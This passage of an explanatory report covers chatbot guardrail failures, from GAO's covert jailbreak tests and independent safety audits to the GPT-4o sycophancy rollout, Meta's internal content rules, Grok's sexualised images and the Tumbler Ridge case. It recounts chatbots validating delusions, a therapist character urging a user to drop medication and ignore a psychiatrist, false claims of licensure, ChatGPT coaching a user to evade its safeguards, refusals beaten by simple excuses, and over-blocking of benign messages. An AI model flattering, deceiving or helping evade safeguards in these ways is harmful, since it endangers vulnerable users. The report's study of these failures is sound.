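All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. An OpenAI spokesperson told ABC News, as quoted by Tom's Guide, that the testing "took place months ago on an older version of ChatGPT". Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the tested versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, the consumer models available that spring. OpenAI had moved on to its GPT-6 family by the time the results came out.

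This is true, and it limits what GAO can claim about the present. GAO's conclusion that the technology is potentially dangerous "in its current state" goes beyond its evidence, which stops in the spring. But the companies were selling the tested versions to the public at the time, with assurances of safety that did not hold for a determined user. Companies now replace their models so often that they will be able to give the same reply to almost any careful outside test. GAO needed roughly half a year to get from its tests to a published report. Someone has to test the new models before anyone can say that the problem has gone away.

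OpenAI gave its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the requests that had produced the 325 responses. The company said that Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, and that it also refused the prompts behind the three responses OpenAI considered violations. GAO did not independently verify these claims.

Even if OpenAI reported the results exactly, a replay is an easy test to pass. The investigators wrote those requests for a different model and adjusted them based on its responses. When Astra refuses one, the replay moves on to the next, whereas a person would stop and try something else. Anthropic's classifiers also held up better against fixed attacks than against people who adapted. The replay is decent evidence that OpenAI has dealt with the failures GAO found, but much weaker evidence about whether GAO's investigators would find new ones if given another 12 hours.

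The other companies described improvements without a comparable test. SpaceXAI told GAO that it had improved "every layer" of its technology, including training the model to refuse harmful requests when the user hides the intent. Anthropic described protections it had added after the tests, and Google said it continues to improve its models. Any of these changes could be substantial, but an outsider can't judge that from a company's letter.

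### What a covert test costs

GAO ran its tests in secret, which made them realistic because no company could prepare for them or give the investigators special treatment. It also withheld its prompts and methods from the public so that nobody could copy them, which made the tests hard to check. Walsh told Cybernews that there was a "rigorous internal debate" over whether to publish. He decided that staying silent would mean ignoring the problem.

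Withholding the methods was the responsible choice, but it prevents outside researchers from repeating the work and may also have slowed repairs. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. Yet in October Anthropic was still asking for enough detail to reproduce the results, and according to WFTV it said it could not verify them. OpenAI evidently had enough detail to find and rerun the requests. If a weakness remained in the autumn, the company responsible for fixing it may have known less about it than the auditors did.

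In the letter that WFTV quotes, Anthropic accepted that a persistent tester can draw harmful material out of an AI model. It also told GAO that it uses several safeguards because it assumes any single one can fail. That is a sensible design, but GAO's investigators tested whole products with all their safeguards in place, and the safeguards together did not stop them.

### Is it getting harder?

Before it tested anything, GAO had similarly warned in a short December 2025 briefing, *Malicious Use Of Generative AI*, that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse, even with safeguards. The public would benefit more from knowing how much effort a bypass takes and whether that amount is rising.

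Getting past the guardrails has become harder for some subjects. Bengio and colleagues concluded at the start of 2026 that attacks designed to draw harmful answers out of models had become more difficult, although users could still sometimes succeed. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, compared two models released six months apart. Its specialists needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one, roughly forty times as long.

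The increase is large, but it comes from only two models in one subject, and it measures how long the work takes specialists. Needing seven hours of expert work may be enough to stop most people, but a well-organised group could easily put in that time. The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, including the later model, which took longer to jailbreak.

GAO's 12 hours are not directly comparable with the institute's seven, or with the 1,700 hours that testers spent on Anthropic's newest classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. GAO needed answers for only one plan on each platform, not a universal jailbreak, and neither of its scenarios involved the kinds of weapon that Anthropic's classifiers cover.

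That last difference probably explains a good part of the contrast. Companies have put their most expensive protections around the few subjects where they fear the worst outcomes. Requests about more ordinary violence may meet little besides refusal training and general monitoring. If so, bypassing the guardrails can be getting much harder for a would-be bioweapons maker but only somewhat harder for everyone else, and a company's report of progress against bioweapons can be true despite GAO's results. Those results fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because GAO did not test the heavily guarded subjects.

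### Why the differences between providers matter

The UK institute also found large differences in how well safeguards held up, depending on the company and the type of harmful request. More capable models were not reliably better protected. A buyer therefore cannot assume that the newest or most capable model is the hardest to misuse, or that safeguards that hold up well against harmful biology requests will do so against fraud.

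Differences in guardrail strength between services matter because a determined user can try several. Suppose a person tries each of four services once. Three have guardrails that this person would get past 5 per cent of the time, and the fourth has weaker ones that the person would get past 60 per cent of the time. If the attempts are independent, the person has about a 66 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the three companies with stronger guardrails spend heavily and cut their failure rate to 1 per cent, that chance falls only to 61 per cent. If the fourth company instead cuts its rate to 20 per cent, with the others unchanged, the chance falls to 31 per cent.

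The rates are invented, and some real people will only ever use the app they already have. A careful provider makes a real difference for them. But the most determined users are the most likely to try a second service after the first one refuses, and a careful provider cannot stop them. Improving its own guardrails protects the public from misuse of its own product, but it does not improve the guardrails on the weakest widely available service. An open-weight model whose owner has removed the refusals may be weaker still.

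## Do guardrails protect people who are not trying to defeat them?

A 15-year-old who tells a chatbot that she can't see a way forward isn't trying to defeat its guardrails, and she may not know they exist. To protect her, the system has to detect from her messages or her account that she is young and in trouble.

GAO's tests did not measure whether guardrails protect people who are not trying to defeat them. A flat refusal works against a determined user because it withholds the dangerous information. But if the user is someone in despair, a flat refusal may end the only conversation they are having about it. A warm reply can do more damage than a refusal if it agrees that nobody else would understand. Someone in despair is also unlikely to report a bad answer, because they may mistake it for good advice.

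Researchers have used staged conversations and automated audits to study how well chatbots protect people who aren't trying to defeat their guardrails, and several bereaved families have sued AI companies. This evidence shows ways protection can fail, but not how often it fails real users.

### Teenagers who announce violent plans

In November and December 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys to test ten popular chatbots. CCDH is an advocacy group that campaigns for stricter rules for online platforms. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers ran 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and attacks on synagogues. The chatbots gave "actionable assistance" in about 75 per cent of responses and discouraged violence in 12 per cent.

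According to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, the researchers deliberately included clues to the supposed boys' intentions in the messages, such as racist remarks and antisemitic ideas, for the chatbots to pick up. Read as a whole, the conversations gave the chatbots plenty of reason to stop helping.

Claude discouraged violence in 76 per cent of its responses. If each chatbot supplied the same number of responses, the other nine averaged about 5 per cent. Claude and Snapchat's My AI were the only chatbots that refused more than half the time, while Meta AI assisted in 97 per cent of responses and Perplexity in all of them. Claude's result shows that a product on general sale can detect such clues and respond to them much more often than most did.

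CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, argues that the requests called for "an immediate and total refusal". Not everyone would agree, and the overall figure depends partly on where the researchers drew the line. ChatGPT, for example, provided maps of a high school campus. A map is harmless in most conversations, so whether this answer was a failure depends on how clear the earlier warning signs were. In seven cases, Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, produced messages that actively encouraged violence, which is harder to defend.

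Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* calls the findings eyebrow-raising but limited in scope and statistical rigour. The 75 per cent figure comes from responses to 18 scripted situations that most 13-year-olds will never ask a chatbot about. Sending the same messages from adult accounts would show how much the user's age mattered. Claude is meant only for adults, so any special settings for teenagers probably contributed little to its better result.

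Google and OpenAI replied that they had introduced new models since the study, and Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem. OpenAI also introduced age prediction after the tests. Only repeating the tests could show whether these changes helped, as with GAO's results.

In an earlier study, CCDH tested only ChatGPT, using accounts that posed as teenagers. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that the chatbot often shared helpful information, including a crisis hotline, but that when it refused to answer, the researchers easily got around the refusal with a simple excuse for wanting the information. An embarrassed teenager might tell the same lie without thinking of it as an attack. Protection for young users therefore has to withstand small evasions, even if it need not withstand someone as skilled as GAO's investigators.

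### Four consumer chatbots under pressure

A team at McGill University in Canada ran a larger and more systematic test in May and June 2026 (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026, *Online Harms AI Audit*). They tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI against ten harmful aims, each in English and French. The categories, which include inducing children to harm themselves, cyberbullying and incitement to violence, come from a Canadian online safety bill that the team supports.

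An AI model played the user. It opened with a harmless subject, such as coping with pressure at school, and moved towards the harmful aim over up to 20 turns. Another model, from a company outside the four, judged whether each reply was a refusal and, if not, how convincing and specific it was. These ratings produced a score from 0 to 1, and the guardrails counted as having failed if a reply reached 0.75. People then reviewed the transcripts to check that judging errors were rare. Of 420 valid runs, 145 (35 per cent) ended with the harmful content in full.

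Steel and colleagues state that this procedure simulates a determined user who knows something about overcoming refusals, so the 35 per cent figure does not measure the risk to a child who simply asks for help. The audit also recorded whether each chatbot offered a crisis line or similar resource, which is more relevant to that child. In self-harm conversations where a chatbot offered a resource, it typically did so by the second turn, and in 86 per cent of them by the fourth, when the simulated user had had little time to apply pressure.

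| Product | Consumer app: runs that produced the harmful content | API: runs that produced the harmful content | Consumer app: response in 12 self-harm runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 67% | 62% | Offered a resource in 5 |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 62% | Offered a resource in 6 |
| Claude | 7% | 2% | Offered a resource in 11 |
| Meta AI | 5% | Not tested | Blocked the conversation in 10 |

Gemini's results are the most worrying. Its app offered no help in seven of the 12 self-harm conversations, and in two of six attempts at one aim it gave details so specific that the researchers redacted them. Claude refused every self-harm request in the audit and nearly always mentioned a source of help.

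Meta AI's low failure rate is harder to interpret because a classifier blocked 87 per cent of the runs, often at the harmless opening message, and sometimes locked the account for 24 hours. Steel and colleagues count a block in a self-harm conversation as correct behaviour, and it does keep dangerous detail from the user. But a teenager who asks about stress at school could get a locked account instead of an answer. The audit did not score wrongly blocked requests, so it favours products that refuse too much.

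Offering a crisis line didn't guarantee a safe answer either. The chatbot still produced the harmful content in three of the 49 runs where it offered one (6 per cent), compared with 37 per cent of the self-harm runs where it didn't. A company that reports only how often its product displays a crisis line would miss those three conversations.

The same test also sometimes gave different results when repeated. In 27 per cent of set-ups (each one aim in one language on one version of a product), some runs succeeded and others failed. Part of this variation came from the simulated user, which wrote new messages each time. Even so, a parent who tries a worrying question once and gets a good answer has learned little about how the product will answer next time.

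ChatGPT's app was safer than its API in the tests, but the researchers could not tell whether the app's guardrails or a different model explained the difference. Their free account mostly received GPT-5.3-mini, a smaller model than the one they tested through the API.

At sign-up, all four products relied on a birth date the user typed in or a box the user ticked, and none verified the user's age. Anthropic asks for proof of age only if it later detects signs that a user is under 18. OpenAI and Meta estimate which users are teenagers. Google allows children under 13 if a parent sets up a supervised account. The companies' disclosures gave no error rates for estimating age, so parents can't know how likely the system is to recognise a child who signs up alone.

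The numbers for any one type of harm are small, and the results describe a few weeks in 2026, so the large gaps between products are more reliable than the exact percentages. Repeating the audit would be cheap, since paid access to models cost about $42, not counting the computing the researchers ran themselves.

### Advice that changed over a long conversation

In *No license required*, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) documented message by message how safeguards weakened during long conversations on Character.AI. They wrote the report for two American consumer groups, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, which want stronger laws on chatbots. Character.AI is a platform for entertainment and role-play, so the results do not carry over directly to a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

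One researcher posed as an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with a prescribed antidepressant. The researcher held one conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each of five popular characters, four presented as therapists and one as a psychiatrist. The most popular character already had 7.3 million user interactions.

The characters at first discouraged the researcher from stopping the medicine suddenly. Two later supported coming off it and gave the researcher a personal plan for doing so. Doctors do sometimes take patients off antidepressants gradually, but it was dangerous for a chatbot with no medical training and no way to examine the patient to offer to take the doctor's place.

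One therapist character changed its advice about stopping the user's medicine more than once. At the 48th message it asked about side effects and whether the user had talked to a doctor. About 15 messages later it praised the decision to stop. At the 68th message it warned of withdrawal symptoms and recommended a doctor's guidance, so a tester who ended the test there would have recorded a safe answer. By about the 97th message it was proposing a schedule for reducing the dose. When the user mentioned that their psychiatrist thought the medicine was helping, the character suggested forgetting professional advice "for a moment".

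The psychiatrist character stayed cautious for longer and didn't endorse coming off the medicine until around the 150th message. Both conversations fit the explanation that a model's earlier replies make similar later ones more likely. They can't establish it, because the researcher kept returning to the wish to stop, and that persistence may have mattered as much as the length of the conversation. Separating the two would take many repeated conversations, some short and some long, and Hengesbach and Winters had one for each character. They present their work as an exploration of what can happen, and it supports that claim well.

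Users also got contradictory information about the characters. Character.AI displays a notice under the conversation that the character is not a real person and that its statements are fiction. But all five characters promised confidentiality when the researcher asked, even though the company's terms allow it to use what people write. One also falsely claimed to be licensed. A user who has come to trust a character over a hundred messages may well believe it rather than the notice.

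### What the suicide cases allege

Three teenagers' deaths have become central to the debate about chatbots and self-harm. Their deaths and their use of chatbots are established, but much of the other information about the cases comes from lawsuits, in which each side presents the evidence that helps its case.

Adam Raine died by suicide at 16, some months after he began using ChatGPT for homework. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, his family alleges that the chatbot empathised with his suicidal thoughts and encouraged him to share more of them. According to Hengesbach and Winters, the complaint also alleges that ChatGPT later gave him information about a method, discouraged him from confiding in loved ones and offered to help write a note.

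In its November 2025 answer to the suit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use, including the rule against getting around its safeguards. That argument may or may not succeed in court, but it is a weak defence of the product's design, because a suicidal teenager who makes up an excuse to get past a refusal is still someone the guardrail exists to protect.

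Outside the case, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its systems had failed to block some content they should have blocked, usually because a classifier rated the content as less serious than it was. In September 2025 it announced further changes, including stronger protections for teenagers and a way for users to name trusted contacts (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). These changes suggest that the earlier protections were inadequate, but they don't show what happened in any one conversation.

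Sewell Setzer III was 14 and Juliana Peralta was 13 when they died by suicide after extensive conversations with Character.AI chatbots. Their families allege that the chatbots sent the teenagers sexually explicit and abusive messages, and failed to intervene or offer resources when they shared suicidal thoughts. The families also say the teenagers withdrew from people around them.

Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations from 25 November 2025, after several families sued. In January 2026 it agreed to settle five lawsuits, including those over both deaths. Steel and colleagues report that Google joined the settlement with Setzer's mother. The parties did not immediately publish the terms. A settlement avoids a trial, so it doesn't establish whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

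Adults have made similar claims. Late in 2025, OpenAI faced seven more lawsuits over harm allegedly linked to its GPT-4o model. One plaintiff, Hannah Madden, was 32 and had first used ChatGPT for work. She alleges that it encouraged delusions, including the idea that she wasn't human, and affirmed her suicidal thoughts during a crisis. She later entered involuntary psychiatric care.

In all these cases, it is easier to prove that a guardrail failed than that the failure caused the harm. A complete chat log can show that the system detected danger and carried on, or never detected it. Proving cause also requires judging what would have happened without the chatbot, which depends on the person's health, family, other influences and access to help. A company may owe its users better protection even if nobody can prove that it would have saved a particular life.

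### How many users show signs of suicidal planning

OpenAI's own figures give some idea of how often its protections have to work. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) that about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025), so this amounts to about 1.2 million people each week.

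OpenAI says these estimates are initial and may change significantly. The count includes some false alarms. If the system wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 of the other users, about 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be mistakes. But the count also leaves out people who conceal their plans or only hint at them. Adding the weekly totals together could count the same person more than once.

The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. People have suicidal thoughts in every society, and a service with 800 million users will hear from many of them. Some probably turn to it because they are already desperate and nobody else is awake. Researchers also can't tell from a count of worrying conversations whether the chatbot made a person worse or persuaded them to phone a friend. To measure its effect, they would have to compare similar people who did and didn't use it, or follow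 users from before they started.

The figure does show how many people bad responses could affect. At a hypothetical rate of one in 100, the chatbot would respond badly to 12,000 of those 1.2 million people in a week.

### Evidence of benefit and improvement

Some people find these conversations helpful. Hengesbach and Winters, who are critical of the industry, describe a study in which users of generative AI chatbots reported better relationships and progress in healing from trauma and loss. In another study, people who used a chatbot designed for therapy reported fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression. The second result is less relevant to ChatGPT or Character.AI, because the therapy chatbot's developers trained it on established therapy practice. Self-reports from satisfied users also can't show how they would have fared with other help.

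Many of them may not have had other help. Hengesbach and Winters cite an estimate that the United States has an average of 1,600 people with anxiety or depression for every available care provider. They also cite research that links heavier daily chatbot use with greater loneliness and less contact with other people. The heavier use could be a cause or a result of the loneliness, since lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot.

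Newer models have improved, by OpenAI's measures. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm in real use by 65 per cent. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, the share of satisfactory responses rose from 77 to 91 per cent. Clinicians who compared answers found 52 per cent fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with each other about what a good answer was 71 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the subject.

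It would be wrong to apply the remaining 9 per cent to the 1.2 million people, because OpenAI chose those test conversations for their difficulty. OpenAI also counts a response as satisfactory if it follows the company's own guidelines. It has not shown that the people who received such responses felt better or got help.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports further gains from training ChatGPT to use earlier warning signs. In long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50 per cent where the subject was suicide and self-harm, and by 16 per cent where it was harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. A 50 per cent improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40 to 60 per cent, leaving 40 per cent unsafe, or from 60 to 90 per cent, leaving 10 per cent unsafe.

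The McGill audit offers a small independent check on another company's progress. Google released a new Gemini model during the study, so the researchers ran the same tests on both versions through the API. Attempts to get self-harm content succeeded in 10 of 12 runs with the older model and four of 12 with the newer one. Gemini offered a crisis resource in two of the self-harm runs with the older model and nine with the newer one. But requests for messages to bully a child succeeded in one of six runs with the older model and all six with the newer one. The failure rate across all categories barely changed, from 58 to 62 per cent.

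## What happens when the company sets the limit wrong or ignores a warning?

Some failures begin with a company's decision, such as choosing a poor training goal or not sharing a warning outside the company, and could occur even if every classifier and refusal worked as designed.

### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, much more *sycophantic*, or inclined to pander to users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

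The problem arose in training, where OpenAI scores a model's practice answers using several reward signals, for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and such feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

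Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model looked good. An *A/B test*, in which a small share of users receive the new version so that the company can compare their reactions, also went well. But some of the experienced staff who talked to the model themselves thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and launched the model.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a less flattering account, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that test users had been more likely to come back to the new version every day. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. But OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The difference matters because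 a company needs a better test if its staff are only vaguely uneasy, but needs to listen to them if they have already named the problem.

OpenAI did need a better test, because its launch process had no check for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Yet sycophancy was against OpenAI's own Model Spec, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

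OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, and users immediately complained about the model's absurd praise. By Sunday the company had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and it later described the launch as "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests and to block future launches over behaviour problems even when user tests looked good.

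The rollback solved less than it appeared to, because the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had complained were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. ChatGPT did not get a noticeably less validating default model until GPT-5 in August.

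Altman and other executives had also received earlier warnings in March, in puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no human had, or was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The April update was live for only a few days, so it probably explains few of these cases.

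Some users then complained that the safer model, GPT-5, was cold, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers who preferred its warmth. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, it said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of daily users, so that is still hundreds of thousands of people.

### Meta's rules on conversations with children

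OpenAI's model broke the company's written policy. At Meta, the written policy was itself the problem.

On 14 August 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. Staff and contractors used it to decide which chatbot behaviour to accept when they built and trained the company's products. According to the summary in Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), the rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child, generate false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

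According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved these rules. A classifier that enforced them perfectly would have let through a flirtatious message to a child.

The document included the caveat that its standards did not necessarily describe ideal or even preferable answers. That is a partial defence, since a company can tolerate an answer without wanting its chatbot to give it. But contractors who judge answers against such a standard have no reason to mark a tolerated answer as wrong, so training won't discourage it.

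Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters sent questions earlier that month, so the correction took less than two weeks. Senator Edward Markey's office complained in a letter to Meta that the company had not revised the rules until Reuters made them public. Reuters reported that the change came slightly earlier, between its questions and publication, but in both accounts an outsider prompted it. Markey had already written to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the company's chatbots in September 2023.

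The document is strong evidence of what Meta was willing to accept, but it doesn't show how many children had such conversations or why so many senior people agreed to it. Deleting a passage from the rules also doesn't retrain a model that engineers have already tuned under them. In Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School said she was puzzled that the company allowed some of the material, and she distinguished between a platform that lets a user post something troubling and a company that produces it. Meta has spent years deciding which of its users' posts to leave up, and it may have applied the same tolerance to its own product's output, though nothing in the document proves this.

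### Grok's sexualised images

At the end of December 2025, the social network X made it very easy for users to have Grok alter pictures that other people had posted. Many users asked it to show women, and in some cases children, in underwear or bikinis. Grok complied without needing a jailbreak and posted the results publicly. Anyone who had spent an afternoon before launch testing how the feature could be misused would probably have found the problem.

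CCDH, the advocacy group that also tested chatbots with accounts posing as 13-year-olds, estimated the number of such images from a sample. A table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows that the group sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images Grok had made on X. With the help of AI software, CCDH classed 12,995 of the sample (65 per cent) as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the group estimated there were 23,000 sexualised images of children over 11 days.

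The New York Times gave a lower estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The two estimates are closer than their totals suggest, because the Times counted only women and covered a shorter period. Its estimate works out to about 200,000 images a day, and the higher one to about 270,000.

If CCDH drew its sample at random, the sampling error in the 3 million estimate would be only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on roughly 100 pictures in the sample. The true number could plausibly be between 18,000 and 28,000, even if the software classified every picture correctly.

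The definition of a sexualised image makes a bigger difference. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that CCDH counted sexual positions, bodily fluids and revealing clothing, including swimwear, so the total could include a picture someone requested of himself in swimming trunks. A picture also doesn't show whether the person in it is real or consented, so 3 million is not a count of victims. Even if only one image in ten showed a real person who had not consented, that would be 300,000 images in 11 days.

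On 9 January 2026, X restricted image generation through Grok's replies to paying subscribers but did not change what Grok would draw for them. On 14 January, 16 days after the start of the period that CCDH studied, it announced a block on editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, which applied to subscribers as well. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had become the first countries to block Grok, and regulators elsewhere had opened investigations.

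Neither step removed the images users had already made. On 15 January, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. Even after X took a post down, the image often remained available at its direct URL.

Musk, who controls both X and the company behind Grok, at first joined in by reposting generated images of himself and others in bikinis. A change to Grok had also gone wrong in July 2025, when it gave antisemitic answers after an apparent edit to its system prompt.

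### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. She then killed five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems that scan for misuse, including use that might further violence, had detected the account. OpenAI investigated and closed it. The Wall Street Journal found that some of the posts described scenarios of gun violence and had alarmed staff, according to CP24 (2026). Mother Jones found that the user had discussed attacking a famous real shopping mall, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*.

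CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed staff had considered referring the account to the police. The company decided against a referral because it saw no "imminent and credible risk" of serious physical harm to others, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*.

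The government of British Columbia went further when it sued OpenAI and Altman in California in September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, its complaint alleges that the reviewers who read the chats found a credible risk and recommended a referral, but the company's leadership refused. No court has ruled on this. If it is true, leadership overruled reviewers who had judged the risk correctly.

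The ban also failed, because the user opened a second account. OpenAI identified it only after the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) publicly named the shooter, according to RED FM's *The Tumbler Ridge shooter had another Chat GPT account* (2026). CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) describes conversations published by Mother Jones in which ChatGPT advised the user on how to avoid its safeguards and discussed how effective a gun would be in a classroom. The complaint says OpenAI held a name, an email address, internet addresses and an approximate location for both accounts. Using these details to keep a banned user out would not have required telling anyone outside the company.

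OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the shooting. The provincial government says OpenAI did not mention the account at a previously arranged meeting with provincial officials the day after the attack. The following day, OpenAI asked the province for a police contact.

By 26 February OpenAI had announced stronger procedures for contacting the police and said they would have led it to report the account. The policy it has since published does not require a named target, method and time. By September the company was in direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre and had reviewed past cases. Altman apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier at the time, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

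The office of Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that it would be premature to call the changes sufficient. The Canadian AI Safety Institute was still reviewing OpenAI's practices. A company that already knows how a case ended can easily say its new rule would have caught it. Outsiders would learn more from seeing how staff apply the rule to cases whose outcome nobody knows yet.

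### When should a company call the police?

The old threshold required a threat to be imminent, which excluded plans that were still months away. This attack came nearly eight months after the ban. Imminence is a sensible test for sending officers to someone's home that night, but it is less sensible if the police could do something slower, such as speaking to the family or checking whether there are guns in the house.

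OpenAI is cautious about referring users to the police because needless referrals harm people. It has pointed out that a police visit can distress the account holder, and for someone in a mental health crisis it could be dangerous. Many automatic flags are false alarms, but this matters less once trained staff have read the conversations and found them bad enough to close the account, because they have already discarded most of the harmless cases. To judge where the threshold should be, the public would need to know how many accounts OpenAI closes for violent content, how many of those it refers to the police, and what the police find when they follow up.

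At least under its own terms, OpenAI was largely free to decide whether privacy should stop it from reporting a user. Tom's Hardware reports that the privacy policy in force in June 2025 for users outside the United States and the European Union allowed, but did not require, the company to share personal data with authorities to protect the public. A low threshold for reporting can do harm even if no officer ever visits, because people with violent thoughts they would never act on may stop talking about them, including to a system that might have steered them towards help.

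OpenAI cited privacy again when it tried to keep the chat logs secret in court. According to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026), a US judge rejected its arguments on 3 December 2026 and allowed only narrow redactions, such as removing advice on weapons. She noted that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest and that the province wanted the logs released. The ruling concerns a dead user's records in a lawsuit, so it offers little guidance on when a company should report someone who is alive and has harmed nobody.

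A provider with users in most countries also has to decide which police force to call. It may not know where the user lives, and a report sent to the wrong office may go unread. OpenAI asked for an RCMP contact two days after the shooting, which suggests that it had no ready channel to the national police of a neighbouring country. It now has a direct line, which solves that problem for Canada. Referrals may carry different risks elsewhere, since some governments treat political dissent as a violent threat and would welcome such reports. If a company used a single threshold worldwide, it would report either too little in Canada or too much in those countries.

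British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*). A call could have done so, but the police might also have found no grounds to act. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that the inquest will examine how the shooter got the weapons, whether mental health care was available in the area, and the role of AI. OpenAI's decision not to call the police may have been wrong given what its staff knew in June 2025, whether or not a call would have prevented the shooting.

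A clearer rule on calling the police would not deal with every ignored warning. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions* describes a lawsuit in which a Californian woman alleges that OpenAI flagged her former partner's account as a threat and that a human reviewer restored it the next day, although the chat logs named specific targets. When she reported him herself in November 2025, the company replied that her report was serious, but she says she heard nothing more. The police arrested him in January on charges that included bomb threats. If her account is accurate, OpenAI did not have to guess whether someone was in danger or work out which police force to contact, because the person at risk had written to it.

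### Different incentives in the four cases

Commercial pressure is easiest to see in the GPT-4o case, because OpenAI says it released the update based on users' reactions. The pressure continued after the rollback. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. Many users hated the April version, so the wish to please them also explains why OpenAI withdrew it so fast. The same incentive protects users much less against flattery they enjoy.

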